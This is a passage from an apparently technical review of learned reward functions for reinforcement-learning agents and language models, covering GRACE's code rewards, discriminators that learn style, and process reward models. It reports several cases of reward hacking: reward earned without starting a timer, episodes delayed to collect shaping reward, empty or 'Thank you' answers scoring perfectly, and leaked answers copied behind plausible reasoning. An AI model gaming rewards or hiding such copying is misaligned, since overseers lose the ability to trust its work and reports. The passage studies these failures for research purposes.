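The comparison with GAIL is uneven, though. GRACE's programs read a grid of exact codes for each object and its colour, while GAIL's reward model was a small vision-language model that worked from images. Both methods used only the last state of each demonstration as a positive example. BabyAI ends a task when the agent succeeds, so that state is always a success, and GRACE mainly learned from the demonstrations what success looks like.

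The language model may also have seen BabyAI's public code during training, so Sapora and colleagues added three new tasks to guard against this. On two of them, even the true reward produced almost no success, so little can be learned from them. On the third, which involved matching a door to a key, training with GRACE's reward worked far less well than training with the true reward. GRACE's programs had perfectly separated expert states from other states on every BabyAI task, including in held-out data, so perfect separation doesn't guarantee a reward that trains a good agent.

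#### Phone tasks and the timer program

The tests on AndroidWorld, a simulated phone, are closer to the work of a language-model agent. GRACE learned from recordings of people using the Clock app, with 12 demonstrations of setting a timer and eight of each of two stopwatch tasks. The negative examples were trajectories from other apps. A 3-billion-parameter vision-language model was then trained on the resulting rewards. Sapora and colleagues present the results as training curves averaged over the three tasks, so a failure on one task could go unnoticed.

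The timer program itself is published in full. If the user asks for five minutes, the agent has to type 5, 0, 0, and the program pays as follows:

| State of the phone | Reward |
|---|---|
| Timer tab open, nothing typed | 0.20 |
| "5" typed | 0.43 |
| "50" typed | 0.67 |
| "500" typed, timer not started | 100 |

Anyone who reads the program can immediately see that an agent earns the full reward without starting the timer, and this is noted in a code comment. That may be correct for a task that asks only for the time to be entered, but it would be wrong for a user who needs the timer to run. The demonstrations don't show whether the timer must be started, because the negative examples came from other apps and none showed a timer that was set but not started.

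#### What else the code reveals

A published reward program for BabyAI rewards the agent for delaying the end of its task. The program gives 100 when the target is directly in front of the agent, and otherwise 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to the target. An agent standing next to the target but facing away receives 0.5 per step. In a 100-step episode, it could collect almost 50 extra points by waiting there and turning to face the target on the last step. The episode would still count as a success, so the success rate would not expose the flaw. Proper potential-based shaping would not create this incentive.

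In another program, written for a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, the comments describe a bonus for negative values of two measurements, but the code subtracts points for them. GRACE's Hopper agents nevertheless scored an average of 2,143 with rewards written by GPT-4o, close to the 2,212 achieved with the true reward. The Hopper code also refers to measurements only by number, so a person can follow the arithmetic without knowing what behaviour it rewards.

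Code narrows the ambiguity in the reward. A short program applies the same rule to many states, so it can't easily give each history its own arbitrary potential, and the language model tends to write rules that make sense to people. But several sensible rules can still fit the same demonstrations. On the two-door task, GRACE often produced a reward that ignored the required order for opening the doors. On the sorting task, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both objects, wherever they landed. Sapora and colleagues note that a relevant negative example fixes such errors, so someone has to notice them or let an agent find them by chance.

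Rewards with the same goal also differed in how well they trained the agent. With an early reward program, the agent got stuck on the two-door task. It learned the task quickly after the researchers asked the language model for a reward that rose steadily along the expert's trajectory.

### Discriminators that learn style

R-AIRL's experiment without the answer comparison also tests whether the critic relies on style. The critic's rewards had a correlation of 0.28 with a solution's format and only 0.18 with its correctness. With the answer comparison and planted errors, the correlation with format fell to 0.11 and the correlation with correctness rose to 0.54. A discriminator that only separates the expert's text from the model's can therefore depend more on presentation than on reasoning.

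*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) gives a similar warning from a physical table game in which agents move a peg to hit a ball. The researchers took expert states, changed only the distance between peg and ball, and recorded the output of a GAIL discriminator. The output fell steadily as the distance grew, so the discriminator had learned a relevant feature. But the output varied only between 0.50 and 0.52, and the agent trained with this discriminator played badly. The expert moved at about 0.2 metres per second, compared with 1.0 for the agent, so the discriminator may have relied on speed instead. Probing one feature can therefore show that a reward responds to it without showing that the feature has much influence.

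A discriminator's reward for the same behaviour changes with its negative examples, as in the shopping example. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows this for a student model that learns from a teacher's text. The reward there depends explicitly on which of the student's answers the discriminator is trained on as negative examples.

The objection about style is weaker when style is part of the task. Cai and colleagues also used RARO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write poems. GPT-5, as judge, preferred this model's poems to the expert's 25.0% of the time, and an SFT model's poems to the expert's 5.9% of the time. The critic seems to have learned to reward something that a separate judge also prefers, although both are language models and may share a bias toward polished writing.

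### Step rewards that rise while success falls

Process reward models for reasoning can fail in the same way as AgentPRM's value model, with success falling while the learned reward keeps rising. The most detailed experiments are in mathematics, where a program can measure how far success falls.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model by GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, using only the scores of a process reward model. They tried two such models:

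| Process reward model | What it estimates | Reward after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | chance of success | above 0.8 | at most 3–4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | whether each step is correct | 1.0 | 0% |

With the Qwen reward, the policy learned to write only that it would solve the problem step by step. This output received a perfect score because it contained no mathematical errors. With the Skywork reward, the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions.

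Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the Skywork gain came from style by having a language model reword the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rewording cut it to 0.472, so they attribute 43% of the gain to style. The remaining 57% wasn't real progress either, since almost all the answers were still wrong.

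This was a hard test for the reward models. A model this small solves almost no AIME problems to begin with, so there were few good solutions to reinforce, and accuracy was likely to be low with any reward. The experiment also had no outcome-only run for comparison. The rise in the score is more informative than the low accuracy.

*Stop Summation* is a fairer test because its policies could already solve many of the problems. Its reward model learned from human labels for each step and set a new record on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first error in a solution. Training on the sum of the reward model's step scores still collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Using the lowest step score instead of the sum delayed the collapse until update 270.

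Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their policies gamed the reward:

- Some wrote about how to approach the problem and never solved it, because planning steps scored higher than attempted solutions.
- Some put the whole solution into one enormous step. This came from a flaw in how the training compared solutions with different numbers of steps.
- Some wrote only "Thank you" or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step without seeing what follows, so it had no way to know that the solution would end there.

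Planning without solving resembles the behaviour of Fan and colleagues' WebShop agent, which learned to browse instead of buying. For an agent, the equivalent of an empty answer would be declaring a task finished immediately. The ProcessBench result also limits what R-AIRL's error-location test can establish, because a reward model can be excellent at finding errors in ordinary solutions and still give high scores to text that never appears in them.

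None of these reward models came from demonstrations. IRL has a partial defence against new exploits, because a discriminator that keeps training on the policy's latest output can learn to penalise them. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) relies on such retraining to keep the reward up to date with the student. This defence is lost when the reward is frozen for reuse, and reuse is one of the main reasons to infer a reward.

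### Outcome rewards are gamed too

Supporters of step rewards can reply that outcome rewards have loopholes as well. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that contains the answer. A model that copies the answer may write plausible reasoning that hides the copying, and it still earns the full outcome reward because the checker looks only at the final answer.

*Stop Summation* reports that the checker failed in one run that combined verified answers with step scores. It began to accept long, repetitive solutions that contained the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues then tried giving such solutions no reward, but the policy learned kinds of repetition that their detector missed. The run isn't a clean test of outcome-only training, because it also used step scores, at double their usual weight.

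*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that gaming the reward is a structural result of training capable models on imperfect substitutes for the real goal, and that better exploration and credit assignment may not be enough to fix it. If so, spreading a flawed outcome reward more accurately over the steps would only teach the agent to exploit the flaw sooner.

Outcome checkers and learned rewards still differ in how easily a policy can exploit them. An exact checker for mathematics answers has few loopholes, and they tend to be specific, such as a leaked answer. A learned reward can be wrong about any text unlike its training data, and a policy can produce a great deal of such text. Checkers for agent tasks fall somewhere in between because they often inspect only part of the final state, as GRACE's timer program does.

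Demonstrations could help close some of the checker's loopholes. If an expert never opens the file containing the answers, that is evidence that opening it isn't part of the task, and a discriminator might penalise an agent for doing so even when the checker accepts the result. Testing this would require a task with a known loophole, honest demonstrations and a count of how often agents trained on each reward exploit the loophole.
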